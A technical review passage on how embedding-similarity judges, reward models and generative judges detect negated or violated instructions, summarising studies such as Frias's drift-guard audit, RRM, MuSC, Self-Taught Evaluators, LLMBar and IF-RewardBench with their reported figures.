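An AUROC of zero means that every weakened instruction scored closer to the original than every faithful rewrite did. Each figure covers only a few examples, but both sets show the same pattern, with negation near chance and the smaller edits far below it. These smaller edits can matter a great deal, as when changing "must" to "should" turns a requirement to ask before deleting files into a recommendation.

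### Separating meaning from word overlap

People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they can restate it in entirely different words. Frias measured word overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap with the original instruction averaged about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. A judge that measured only word overlap would therefore rate reversals as closer to the original than full restatements.

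To separate the two influences, Frias used a 2 by 2 design that crosses meaning with word overlap, so each original sentence has four variants. The table illustrates the design with invented variants of the instruction about the study drug.

| | Overlap 0.69 | Overlap 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Withhold the study drug from every participant who mentions chest tightness | Anyone with a tight chest should not receive trial medication |
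| Opposite meaning | Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness | Anyone with a tight chest should receive trial medication |

A naturally written test compares the bottom-left cell with the top-right one, so meaning and overlap change together. Frias's design also allows comparisons within a column, where only the meaning differs, and within a row, where only the overlap differs. The dataset has 80 pairs, built from ten original sentences for each of two tasks: deciding whether two hypotheses are the same, and deciding whether a rewrite preserved a constraint.

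Frias then tested nine encoder configurations, made from seven embedding models. The range covers all nine configurations on both tasks.

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Reversals with high overlap against restatements with low overlap | 0.000–0.040 |
| Same against opposite meaning, with equal overlap | 0.440–0.815 |
| High against low overlap, with equal meaning | 0.975–1.000 |

In the natural comparison, every encoder seemed to treat texts with a changed meaning as closer to the original than paraphrases were. When overlap was equal, most encoders scored above chance, although the production system's encoder scored only 0.535 and 0.440 on the two tasks. The two strongest encoders, BGE and mxbai, did better still when the test compared outright reversals with paraphrases that had the same high overlap, scoring 0.900 and 0.895 on hypotheses and 0.790 and 0.820 on constraints. Their vectors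 therefore contain a good deal of information about meaning, and embedding models' apparent failure to distinguish meanings comes partly from how researchers write the tests.

For this reason, Frias nearly published the mistaken claim that encoders ignore reversals. In all 180 comparisons between a reversal and a full restatement, the reversal had moved the vector less, but a review of the results found that the two differed in overlap. When Frias compared groups with equal overlap, reversals moved the vector more in 29 of 36 cases.

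In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) found a similar mixture with a larger set of ordinary sentences. Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and negated the first sentence of each pair. The table shows how often embedding models placed the original first sentence closer to its negation than to the second sentence.

| Human rating of the pair, from 0 to 1 | Negation closer |
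|---|---|
| 0–0.2 (different topics or little in common) | 99% |
| 0.6–0.8 (roughly equivalent) | 52% |
| 0.8–1 (equivalent or nearly so) | 23% |

Cao concludes that the models treat a negated sentence as roughly equivalent to the original because they give topic and sentence structure more weight than negation. In Cao's data, the models usually scored a close paraphrase as more similar to the original than a negation, but they almost never did so in Frias's natural comparison. This is probably because Cao's close paraphrases share more words with the original than Frias's full restatements do.

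### Fixed thresholds and failed repairs

A check with one threshold can make little use of the information in the vectors, because it does not control how much two texts overlap. Frias found that the best thresholds for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by a median of 0.26. Frias also collected five thresholds, from 0.30 to 0.95, that were in use or recommended by vendors, and applied each to every encoder and task. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

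The thresholds include defaults in LlamaIndex and LangChain, two popular toolkits for building applications with language models. With its default threshold of 0.8, LlamaIndex's answer checker accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. In 20% to 90% of cases where two documents disagreed, LangChain's filter for duplicate documents, set at 0.95, discarded one of them. None of the four test suites that Frias examined included two texts with similar wording and opposite meanings, so developers who ran them would not have seen these errors.

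Frias tried three repairs on the drift guard's rewrites. The first two figures in each column are balanced accuracy, and the last is AUROC.

| Repair | Project's own set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the encoder with mxbai | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine cosine with word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use a cross-encoder trained to detect contradictions | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Mxbai had separated reversals from paraphrases well when their word overlap was equal, but replacing the encoder failed because real rewrites differ in overlap. Combining cosine with word overlap looked promising on the project's own set, and Frias had predicted that it would also work on the separately written set. It did not, because the rule relied on the usual overlap of faithful rewrites, which varied much more in the second set. Their overlap ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 in the project's own set, below the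 average for harmful rewrites, and from 0.06 to 0.79 in the separately written one.

The cross-encoder's failure is less certain. Its result on the separate set has a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.71, and that set has only ten faithful rewrites. The audit also has only one author, who labelled all the pairs, and covers only one deployed system. With ten pairs per cell, most of the individual results for meaning are statistically compatible with chance. The texts are mostly short instructions written by a language model, and the "separate" author was another model session, so neither set shows how the guard would handle a different person's writing.

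The audit also can't show that random negatives cause the problem, because developers don't train embedding models purely on random negatives. Cao notes, for example, that BGE's developers fine-tuned it on labelled data from several tasks.

### Training on contradictions

Li, Etoglu and colleagues (2026) compare types of negatives more directly in *MATCHA*. MATCHA is a small dual encoder that scores a statement against a reference answer. If the reference is "Growth is not affected by caffeine consumption", it should give a high score to "Drinking coffee does not affect your growth" and a low one to "Drinking coffee will stunt your growth". They trained one version with random negatives, one with examples that included contradictions, and a final version with both.

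The table gives the distance between the distributions of scores for right and wrong texts, on a 100-point scale. The wrong texts in MultiNLI are contradictions, and those in TruthfulQA are false answers to questions about common misconceptions. In COCO and NEWTS, the wrong texts are unrelated captions and sentences.

| Training data | MultiNLI | TruthfulQA | COCO | NEWTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random negatives, about 700,000 examples | 3.5 | 3.9 | 42.5 | 21.7 |
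| Contradiction data, about 300,000 examples | 34.7 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 9.1 |
| Both, about 1 million examples | 37.3 | 23.3 | 35.8 | 14.1 |

The version trained on random negatives was best at rejecting unrelated texts but gave contradictions almost the same scores as correct statements. It did so despite having more than twice as much training data as the version trained on contradictions. The two versions were also trained on different collections of text, which may explain some of the gap between them. MultiNLI supplied both training and test examples, but the gap was still large on TruthfulQA, which has no training set.

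Li and colleagues also tested MATCHA with a fixed threshold at the midpoint of its scale, measuring macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for accepted and rejected statements. A judge that accepts everything gets 33%, and a coin toss about 50%. BERTScore, a widely used similarity measure, got 33% on all six main test sets, so it had the same problem as the drift guard. MATCHA got 75% on MultiNLI, 61% on TruthfulQA and 59% on medical notes, a kind of text it was not trained on. MATCHA separates right and wrong statements much more widely than the 23 embedding models in the study, but a fixed threshold still makes many mistakes on unfamiliar text.

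### Side effects of harder training data

The choice of positives can matter as much as the choice of negatives. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences, then fine-tuned MPNet, a general embedding model, to place "I will go to school" closer to "I will probably go to school" than to "I will not go to school". The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, and accuracy on the NevIR negation test rose from 8.1% to 40.6%. However, the average score for ordinary search fell from 43.1 to 35.8, although the average over 56 general datasets fell by less than two points.

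Frias lists this work as one possible foundation for a better drift guard, but the work treats hedged sentences as positives, and its list of hedging words includes "should". An encoder trained this way might get better at noticing negation while becoming even more likely to accept a change from "must" to "should". Whether a hedge is a harmless rewording or a violation depends on the task.

Cao avoids changing the encoder at all. A cosine is a sum of contributions from each dimension of the vectors, so Cao measures how much each dimension $k$ helps to rank a paraphrase above a negation. If $\bar v_k$ is the average contribution over a set of training examples, the dimension gets the weight

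$$w_k = \frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar v_i}},$$

where $a$ controls how strongly the weights favour negation. Cao reports significant improvements on tests of negation. Search can keep using the original vectors, so it loses nothing, but the developer has to know in advance which tasks depend on negation.

Small factual changes are harder to detect. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) built 83,263 triplets, each with an original text, a longer rewrite that keeps its facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed. In one triplet, the near-copy replaces a magnesium surface with a beryllium one. Before fine-tuning, a small embedding model ranked the rewrite above the near-copy in only 0.42% of the test triplets. This is the same kind of comparison as Frias's natural one, because the rewrite has different wording and is about five times as long, so the figure doesn't measure sensitivity to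 facts alone.

Training with the near-copies as hard negatives raised the share to 29.37%. The average cosine was higher for faithful rewrites (0.982) than for near-copies (0.950), even though the model still got most triplets wrong. Training must have moved some near-copies far away while leaving most slightly too close. The rewrites in training were also much longer than the near-copies, so length could have served as a clue. Adeola found almost no relationship between a rewrite's length and the model's preference for it, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

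The fine-tuned model also became worse at judging summaries. The correlation between its scores and experts' ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02. For one news summary that the experts rated perfect, the cosine with the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45. Adeola attributes this to training in which every positive example kept all the facts, which taught the model to penalise omissions. If a model like this were used to check whether responses follow instructions, it might reject a response for being brief even when the instruction asked for brevity.

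### Choosing an encoder for one property

Cosine similarity can work well as a judge when a developer chooses the encoder for a specific property. In *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation*, Hsu, Tseng and colleagues (2026) needed to judge whether a model keeps the same voice, emotion or background sound when it continues a speech recording. They tested eight audio encoders on recordings with two possible continuations, one of which changed the property in question.

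No encoder did well on every test. TitaNet, an encoder for recognising speakers, chose the right continuation 100% of the time when the speaker changed but only 58.5% of the time on one of the two tests of background sound. A version of HuBERT scored 86.5% on that background test and 74.5% on the speaker test. Hsu and colleagues picked the best encoder for each of six properties, and each one beat human listeners on its test. They picked these encoders using the same data that produced the scores, which somewhat inflates the results.

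They then scored each generated continuation by whether it was closer to the correct continuation or to the altered one, which requires no fixed threshold. The resulting rankings of seven speech models had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, against 0.44 for rankings by the usual likelihood measure. The encoder did worse than the likelihood measure on room acoustics, at 0.43 against 0.71. This method needs labelled examples of each property and a reference for both the right and the wrong outcome. A drift guard has neither when an agent rewrites an instruction with constraints that the guard's developer did not foresee.

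## Reward models for chat responses and the negatives they are trained on

Developers of chat models cannot foresee every instruction, so they usually train a reward model on preferences. A person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model learns to score the chosen response higher than the rejected one.

The usual objective is the Bradley-Terry loss. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is

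$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ turns the gap between the rewards into the model's probability that $y_w$ is the better response. This is InfoNCE with a single negative and a temperature of 1.

A random negative is often a good response to another prompt, so a model has to use the prompt to reject it. In a preference pair, both responses answer the same prompt and are usually on topic. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by learning general features of good responses, perhaps length and neat formatting, while making little use of the prompt.

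Unlike a judge that checks only the topic, such a model might give a high score to a well-written summary of railway history when the user asked about coral reefs. Both could overlook a small violation, such as a percentage in a summary that should contain no numbers.

### Reward gaps that hardly depend on the prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested how much the reward gap between two responses depends on the prompt. They used QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model with strong benchmark results, and took preference pairs from two of its training datasets. When they replaced the prompts with random ones, the reward gaps stayed centred on their original values. Mao and colleagues point out that each pair of responses usually occurs with only one prompt, so a model can fit the training data without using the prompt.

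The finding does not show how often the model's preferences are wrong. A response with an arithmetic error is worse than a correct one under most prompts, so some of the gap between their scores should remain when the prompt changes. It is also unclear what the gap should be when both responses are off topic.

Mao and colleagues split the reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $\Delta r(x)$ be the reward gap under prompt $x$. The prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ is the number that satisfies

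$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x|y_1,y_2)}\left[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x)-\Delta r_2\big)\right]=\tfrac12.$$

Subtracting the prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ leaves a reward gap between the two responses that averages zero over prompts. For example, suppose three prompts are equally likely to have produced the pair, and the gaps under them are 3, 2 and 1. The prompt-free gap is their average, 2. If the first prompt is the real one, only 1 of its 3 points is related to the prompt.

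A binary search finds $\Delta r_2$, so no second reward model is needed. During training, Mao and colleagues update the reward model on pairs with small prompt-free gaps and return the others to the pool for later. They report that this improved both the reward model's generalisation and the chat models trained with it.

The weighting of prompts affects what the formula counts as prompt-free. If only one prompt in the data could plausibly have produced a pair of responses, the formula counts the whole reward gap between them as prompt-free, even if the model computed that gap by checking the responses against the prompt.

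### Adding responses from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, reintroduced random negatives into reward modelling so that the model's scores would depend on the prompt. They were concerned about artifacts, which are features such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase that make a response more likely to be preferred whatever the prompt. In their training data, about 60% of the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones, so a model could beat chance by picking the longer response.

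Each preference pair was matched with two others at random, giving six responses, and every combination of two responses was labelled under the original pair's prompt.

| Responses compared | Combinations | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own chosen and rejected responses | 1 | The chosen one wins |
| One of the prompt's own and one from another prompt | 8 | The prompt's own wins |
| Two from other prompts | 6 | Tie |

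Even a response that people rejected is labeled better than another prompt's chosen response, on the assumption that it at least attempts the right task. In these eight combinations, the responses labeled better and worse come from the same pool, so long responses are labeled worse as often as better. A model that scores responses without using the prompt can therefore do no better than chance.

This construction adds 14 examples for each original one, and many are too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the additions and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. That left 2.4 million examples, including the original 700,000, so the ordinary model must have been that far off on about a third of the additions it scored. They then trained a new model on the enlarged set. Both models started from Gemma-2-9b-it and took the prompt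 and the two responses together as input.

The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs for testing reward models. The "Chat Hard" pairs are subtler than the "Chat" ones.

| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| With added pairs | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

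The new model also relied less on length. When each model picked the best of 64 responses, the average length of the selected response fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770. The selected responses' win rate against GPT-4 on a benchmark that corrects for length rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. In another test, Liu and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a tenth of the chosen training responses. The model trained with added pairs was less likely to pick new responses that began with the phrase than the model trained without them.

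But the added pairs contain no deliberate near misses. Anyone can label them by topic alone, so they give the model no direct evidence about formats or forbidden numbers. They do not even rule out a preference for length. Let $t(x,y)$ be 1 if the response is on topic and 0 if it isn't, and let $\ell(y)$ be its length. The score

$$r(x,y)=t(x,y)\,\ell(y)$$

agrees with every added label, since on-topic responses beat off-topic ones and two off-topic responses tie at zero. It still prefers the longer of two on-topic responses. Liu and colleagues argue that their data removes the influence of artifacts on the preference, but a model with this score would fit the added data and keep the influence.

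In practice the influence of length did shrink, perhaps because training can remove a general preference for length more easily than it can restrict that preference to on-topic responses. If so, any improvement on constraints is indirect. With fewer shortcuts available, the model would learn more from original pairs in which the rejected response happens to break an instruction. The gain of 14 points on Chat Hard, where the ordinary model scored close to chance, fits this explanation. The ties seem to matter little, since removing them slightly lowered one measure of the resulting chat model and slightly raised another.

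### Rebuilding the prompt from the response

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) proposed a more direct measure of how much a response depends on its prompt. It treats a response as having two independent causes: the intention behind the prompt, and artifacts such as wordiness or flattery. If a response reflects the intention, it should be possible to infer the prompt from the response.

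The method turns the response into a sparse vector with only 192 active features. A linear decoder then predicts the prompt's vector from this sparse vector, and a lower squared error means a closer match. The training data paired each of 20,000 prompts with four responses from different sources, so that the style varied while the intention stayed the same. This worked better than training on 80,000 prompts with one response each.

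The error enters the Bradley-Terry loss as an extra term. If $e_w$ and $e_l$ are the errors for the chosen and rejected responses and $k$ is a positive constant, the loss is

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)+k(e_w-e_l)\big)\right].$$

When the chosen response matches the prompt better than the rejected one, the extra term is negative, and the reward model has to widen the gap between its rewards for the two responses to compensate. When the chosen response matches the prompt less well, the pair has less effect on training. The trained model's reward is roughly the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the error.

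With this term, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. Used alone, the measure picked a good response over a rewrite with the same content in a different style up to 87.7% of the time, but it picked the response people chose over the one they rejected only about 50% of the time. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the measure complements human preferences instead of copying them. It also means the measure barely helps decide which of two on-topic responses is better.

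Refusals caused another problem, because a safe refusal of a harmful request can look off topic, while a dangerous answer closely matches the request. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the term off when the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected response's by more than a set amount.

Some constraints also cannot be recovered from the response. A summary without numbers could come from a prompt that banned numbers or from one that never mentioned them, so the decoder has little basis for rewarding a response for following the ban.

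### Answering a slightly different instruction

Teaching a judge about constraints requires rejected responses that break them. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) obtains such responses by changing the instruction. A language model answers the original instruction, then writes a closely related instruction with a different meaning and a good answer to it. This second answer becomes the rejected response to the original instruction. It is likely to be fluent and on topic, and to fail mainly because it answers a different request.

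Wang and colleagues used these pairs to train a generative judge based on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, starting from 20,582 real user instructions. For each pair, the current judge wrote up to 15 explanations with verdicts, and the researchers kept one that reached the intended verdict. They trained the judge on these explanations and repeated the process with the improved judge.

Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3% after five rounds of training, without any human preference labels. After one round, accuracy was 83.8% when the bad answers came from modified instructions and 80.7% when a model was asked directly to write a bad answer, probably because deliberately bad answers have more obvious faults.

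The largest gain was on Chat Hard, from 58.9% to 84.2%. RewardBench took many of those pairs from an earlier test whose wrong answers, like the training negatives, respond to a similar but different instruction. Agreement with human preferences in ordinary conversations, measured on MT-Bench, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. The judge was also still biased towards the second position, and was right 91.1% of the time on RewardBench when the better response came second but 85.5% when it came first.

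### Dropping one constraint

A modified instruction can differ from the original in several ways at once. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MuSC*, control the change more closely by removing constraints. The coral-reef instruction from earlier shows how the method works:

1. A language model splits the instruction into its requirements: summarise the article, use three bullet points and include no numbers.
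2. The method drops about 30% of the requirements at random but never the first, which usually defines the task. Here it drops the ban on numbers.
3. The model writes out the shorter instruction, "Summarise this article on coral reefs in three bullet points."
4. The same model answers both versions. One answer to the full instruction begins "Reefs shelter a large share of marine species", and the answer to the shorter one begins "Reefs shelter 25% of marine species".
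5. Both answers become responses to the full instruction, with the first as chosen and the second as rejected.

If a reward model initially scores these responses 2.1 and 1.9, it assigns a probability of $\sigma(0.2)=0.55$ to the right preference, and the loss is 0.60 nats. Widening the gap to 2 would reduce the loss to 0.13. If the responses are otherwise alike, the model can widen the gap only by detecting the percentage.

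Huang and colleagues used the pairs to train the chat model itself rather than a judge. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the model's own probabilities. In place of a separate reward, DPO uses $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before training and $\beta$ is a constant.

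They compared dropping constraints with negating them, which would turn "without numbers" into something like "with plenty of numbers", and with substituting unrelated ones, such as "in the style of a sailor". The table shows how often each chat model met every constraint in an instruction, and its length-corrected win rate on general requests. GPT-4o judged all the results.

| Constraints in the altered instruction | Llama 3 8B, all met | Llama 3 8B, general | Qwen2 7B, all met | Qwen2 7B, general |
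|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 21.1% | 36% | 15.5% |
| Dropped | 34% | 23.4% | 43% | 19.3% |
| Negated | 28% | 18.9% | 37% | 17.8% |
| Substituted | 28% | 20.5% | 39% | 19.1% |

Huang and colleagues inspected the data and concluded that the alternatives had moved the instruction, and hence the response, too far from the original. A summary in a sailor's voice differs from a plain one in nearly every word, so a model can learn little about numbers from the pair. As the share of constraints removed at once rose from 10% to 50%, constraint-following improved and then declined, while performance on general requests fell considerably.

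MuSC's experiment was on a chat model, and the best negatives for training a judge could be different. If every "without numbers" pair has a chosen response without numbers and a rejected response with them, a reward model can learn to penalize numbers under any prompt. The reversed instructions that Zeng and colleagues wrote for search models prevent this by using each pair twice, with the preference swapped the second time. This works with a negated constraint, since "include at least one figure" makes the rejected response the right one, but not with a dropped constraint, because both responses satisfy the shorter instruction.

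### Violations that comply and other telltale signs

Changing the instruction does not guarantee a violation. A model may leave out numbers even when the instruction allows them, and both the "rejected" summary and the chosen one then obey the full instruction. MuSC discards pairs whose two responses are identical, but this check misses pairs of different responses that both comply.

In Wang and colleagues' illustration of their training data, the instruction asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000, and both responses correctly arrive at 35%. The rejected one calls it a percentage increase instead of a percentage difference. In its explanation, the judge gives both responses full marks for accuracy but prefers the first because its term is "more specific". Training on this explanation teaches the judge to justify a preference even when there is hardly any reason for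 one.

Keeping only explanations that reach the intended verdict does not filter out these pairs. A judge that rated two responses equally and chose between them at random would reach the intended verdict at least once in 15 attempts with probability $1-2^{-15}$, or 99.997%. The filter removes a pair only when the judge consistently picks the other response.

Such pairs also increase the risk that the model learns differences unrelated to the constraint. When both responses comply, checking the constraint can't reduce the loss on that pair, so the model can improve only by exploiting some other difference, which may exist if the two responses were produced by different procedures. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, the model writes the rejected answer after seeing the first answer and being asked for something that would not suit the original question, which could leave traces in the style. Rule-made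 captions left similar traces, and CLIP models learned to recognise them. MuSC reduces the risk by having the same model answer both instructions in the same way.

For constraints like a word limit or a ban on digits, a short program can confirm that the rejected response violates the constraint and the chosen one does not. A developer can also test whether a model can guess which response was rejected without seeing the prompt. If it can, something in the responses themselves reveals the answer, though this may be the violation itself if the data never includes the opposite instruction.

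### A verifier trained on one altered answer

Contrastively trained judges can detect fine errors when their training negatives contain them. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, built a verifier called SC-Energy that checks whether several statements can all be true together. One consistent set answers three questions about a desk: it is brown, yes, it is brown, and no, it is not pink. Changing the last answer to "yes", meaning that the desk is pink, makes the set inconsistent but keeps the topic and almost all the words the same.

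SC-Energy processes the whole set at once and assigns it an energy, which should be low for consistent sets. It uses RUBER's margin loss with the sign of the score reversed, and its negatives are near misses instead of random replies. Song and colleagues also merged sets and trained the model to rank the results by inconsistency. For example, two altered sets merged together should have a higher energy than one.

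The model was tested on questions and answers like those about the desk, and on sets of sentences that may contradict each other only when all of them are read together. For example, a train arrives at either 8 or 9, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. The table gives macro-F1, which averages performance on consistent and inconsistent sets. The ordinary classifier was trained on yes-or-no labels.

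| Method | Training data | Questions and answers | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No extra training | 0.926 | 0.710 |
| Ordinary classifier | Both kinds | 0.913 | 0.967 |
| SC-Energy | Both kinds | 0.969 | 0.941 |
| SC-Energy | Questions and answers only | 0.987 | 0.432 |
| SC-Energy | Sentences only | 0.508 | 0.981 |

SC-Energy uses RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, yet it beat GPT-4o on both tests. The ordinary classifier did about as well with the same data, so the contrastive loss was not essential for this. SC-Energy had a clearer advantage at finding which answers were wrong, identifying exactly those answers 92% of the time, compared with 78% for the classifier and 73% for GPT-4o. Song and colleagues attribute this advantage to training on degrees of inconsistency.

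SC-Energy's skill was narrow, as the last two rows show. After training on questions and answers, it scored only slightly above 0.416 on sentences, which is what a model would score by calling every set inconsistent. Adding 200 examples from the sentence data raised its score on sentences to 0.727. On sets of real answers from GPT-4o, SC-Energy was right 68.7% of the time, compared with 59.9% when GPT-4o checked its own answers, but SC-Energy still missed 45% of the inconsistent sets.

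Checking instructions resembles this task in some ways. A near-miss response also keeps the topic but gets one detail wrong, and a response can meet each requirement but fail a condition that links them. But in Song and colleagues' data, statements about the same facts conflict with each other, whereas an instruction to use three bullet points describes the response itself. A judge has to count the bullets because no sentence in the response states how many there are. A developer could have another model describe the response in statements such as "the second bullet contains a percentage", but the check would then depend on that description being complete.

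### Training judges on the reason for a preference

A preference label records which of two responses is better, but not which of their many differences made it better. A hard negative reduces the number of differences. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a generative judge to name the differences that matter.

RightDiff first lists the differences between the two responses and marks each one as material or immaterial. It turns the material ones into criteria, checks both responses against each criterion and gives a verdict. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt specifically asks for them. So writing a paragraph instead of bullet points would be a material difference for the coral-reef instruction, but not for a request that leaves the format open.

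To create training examples, a large language model carries out these steps separately. It writes the criteria from the prompt and the list of differences, without seeing the responses, so that it cannot invent criteria to justify a response it already prefers. Chen and colleagues discard examples whose verdict disagrees with the original preference label. The next stage uses the material differences and criteria from the remaining examples as reference reasons.

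In that stage, the judge practises on new pairs and earns a reward of

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{reasons}}.$$

The first factor is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The second is the share of the reference reasons that the judge's reasons match. A judge that reaches the right verdict and fully matches two of three reference reasons scores 0.67, while one that reaches the wrong verdict scores 0. Each of a judge's reasons can match only one reference reason, and extra reasons do not count, so a judge gains nothing from vague statements or long lists.

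The next table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter judge. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect subtle errors despite differences in style. The last column is the share of cases in which the judge reached the right verdict without the reference reasons.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdict, wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Then rewards for the verdict alone | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
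| Then rewards for verdict and reasons | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Rewarding only the verdict improved RewardBench accuracy but lowered accuracy on RM-Bench and nearly doubled the share of right verdicts with the wrong reasons. The last column makes the full method look somewhat better than it is, because the method is rewarded for the same kind of match with reference reasons that the column measures.

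RightDiff averaged 81.1% over the two benchmarks, the highest in the comparison, ahead of 79.6% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o. On RewardBench alone, an older reward model that gives only a score reached 90.4%. The other models in the comparison are too old to show how RightDiff would perform against today's best general models.

RightDiff also derives its criteria from differences between the responses, so it misses any violation that both share. If both coral-reef summaries contain percentages, it can still pick the better-written one, but its verdict does not show that neither followed the instruction.

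## Judges tested on individual constraints

A judge that checks each summary against each requirement can find the percentages in both. Most such judges are generative, and several benchmarks now measure how often they are right. A contrastive judge of instructions has to compete with these generative judges.

### Polished answers to the wrong instruction

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses in which one response follows the instruction and the other does not. They adapted 100 pairs from existing preference data. In the other 319, which they call adversarial, the failing response often looks better, with a more engaging tone or neater formatting.

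The largest adversarial group has 134 pairs, in which one response answers a similar but different instruction. An embedding model picked the instruction in a dataset most similar to the original, below a similarity limit that kept the two requests distinct. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the similar one. Wang and colleagues later made the rejected responses for *Self-Taught Evaluators* in much the same way.

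To keep only difficult pairs, Zeng and colleagues collected eight verdicts on each candidate pair from ChatGPT-based judges, dropped the pairs that most verdicts got right, and checked the rest by hand. GPT-4, the strongest judge at the time, was right on 93.5% of the natural pairs, 73.1% of the adversarial ones and 64.2% of those with a neighbouring instruction, compared with 50% for guessing.

Better prompts closed part of the gap. Prompting GPT-4 to put honest execution of the instruction first and follow a few other general rules raised its average adversarial score to 80.8%. Also having it write its own criteria for each instruction raised its score on neighbouring instructions from 78.7% to 83.2%, but its adversarial average only to 82.0%.

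Newer judges do even better. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.7% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs for Gemini 3 Flash, and 88.1% for both DeepSeek-V3.2 and Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters. These scores are close to the 94% rate at which experts agreed with one another on LLMBar's labels, so the test can no longer separate good judges very well.

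### Finding one broken constraint

Wen and colleagues built a harder test from 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. For each instruction, a single language model wrote eight responses, so their style varies little. Annotators, or a script where one existed, checked whether each response met each constraint.

One response counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. If an instruction asks for three bullet points and no numbers, three bullet points with a percentage beat a paragraph with a percentage. They aren't ranked against a paragraph without numbers, because each response breaks a constraint that the other meets. Annotators also removed comparisons whose responses differed greatly in writing quality. The better response is the longer one in 49% of comparisons, so preferring longer responses doesn't help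 a judge.

The benchmark tests judges in two ways. In one, the judge gets a checklist of the constraints and answers yes or no to each, and a response's score is its share of yes answers. In the other, the judge compares or scores whole responses without a checklist. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, separately for satisfied and violated constraints. The last two columns give the rank correlation between the judge's ordering of responses and the correct one, which is negative if the judge orders more pairs wrongly than correctly.

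| Judge | F1, satisfied | F1, violated | Ranking with checklist | Ranking whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
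| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | – | – | – | 0.13 |

The judges miss many violations. About a quarter of the constraints are violated. Based on that rate and its two F1 scores, Gemini 3 Pro appears to catch about 60% of violations and wrongly reject about 5% of satisfied constraints. The estimates are about 43% and 6% for GLM-4.6, and about 68% and 5% for people. They are rough because Wen and colleagues averaged F1 over instructions instead of pooling all the constraints.

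Skywork scored 0.13, the best result among eight dedicated reward models, although it had matched DeepSeek on LLMBar. The failing response in LLMBar often answers a different request, while here it may break only one constraint out of five. A reward model can apparently learn to detect an answer to the wrong request without learning to detect a single broken constraint. This fits how developers train these models, on preference pairs that seldom isolate one broken instruction.

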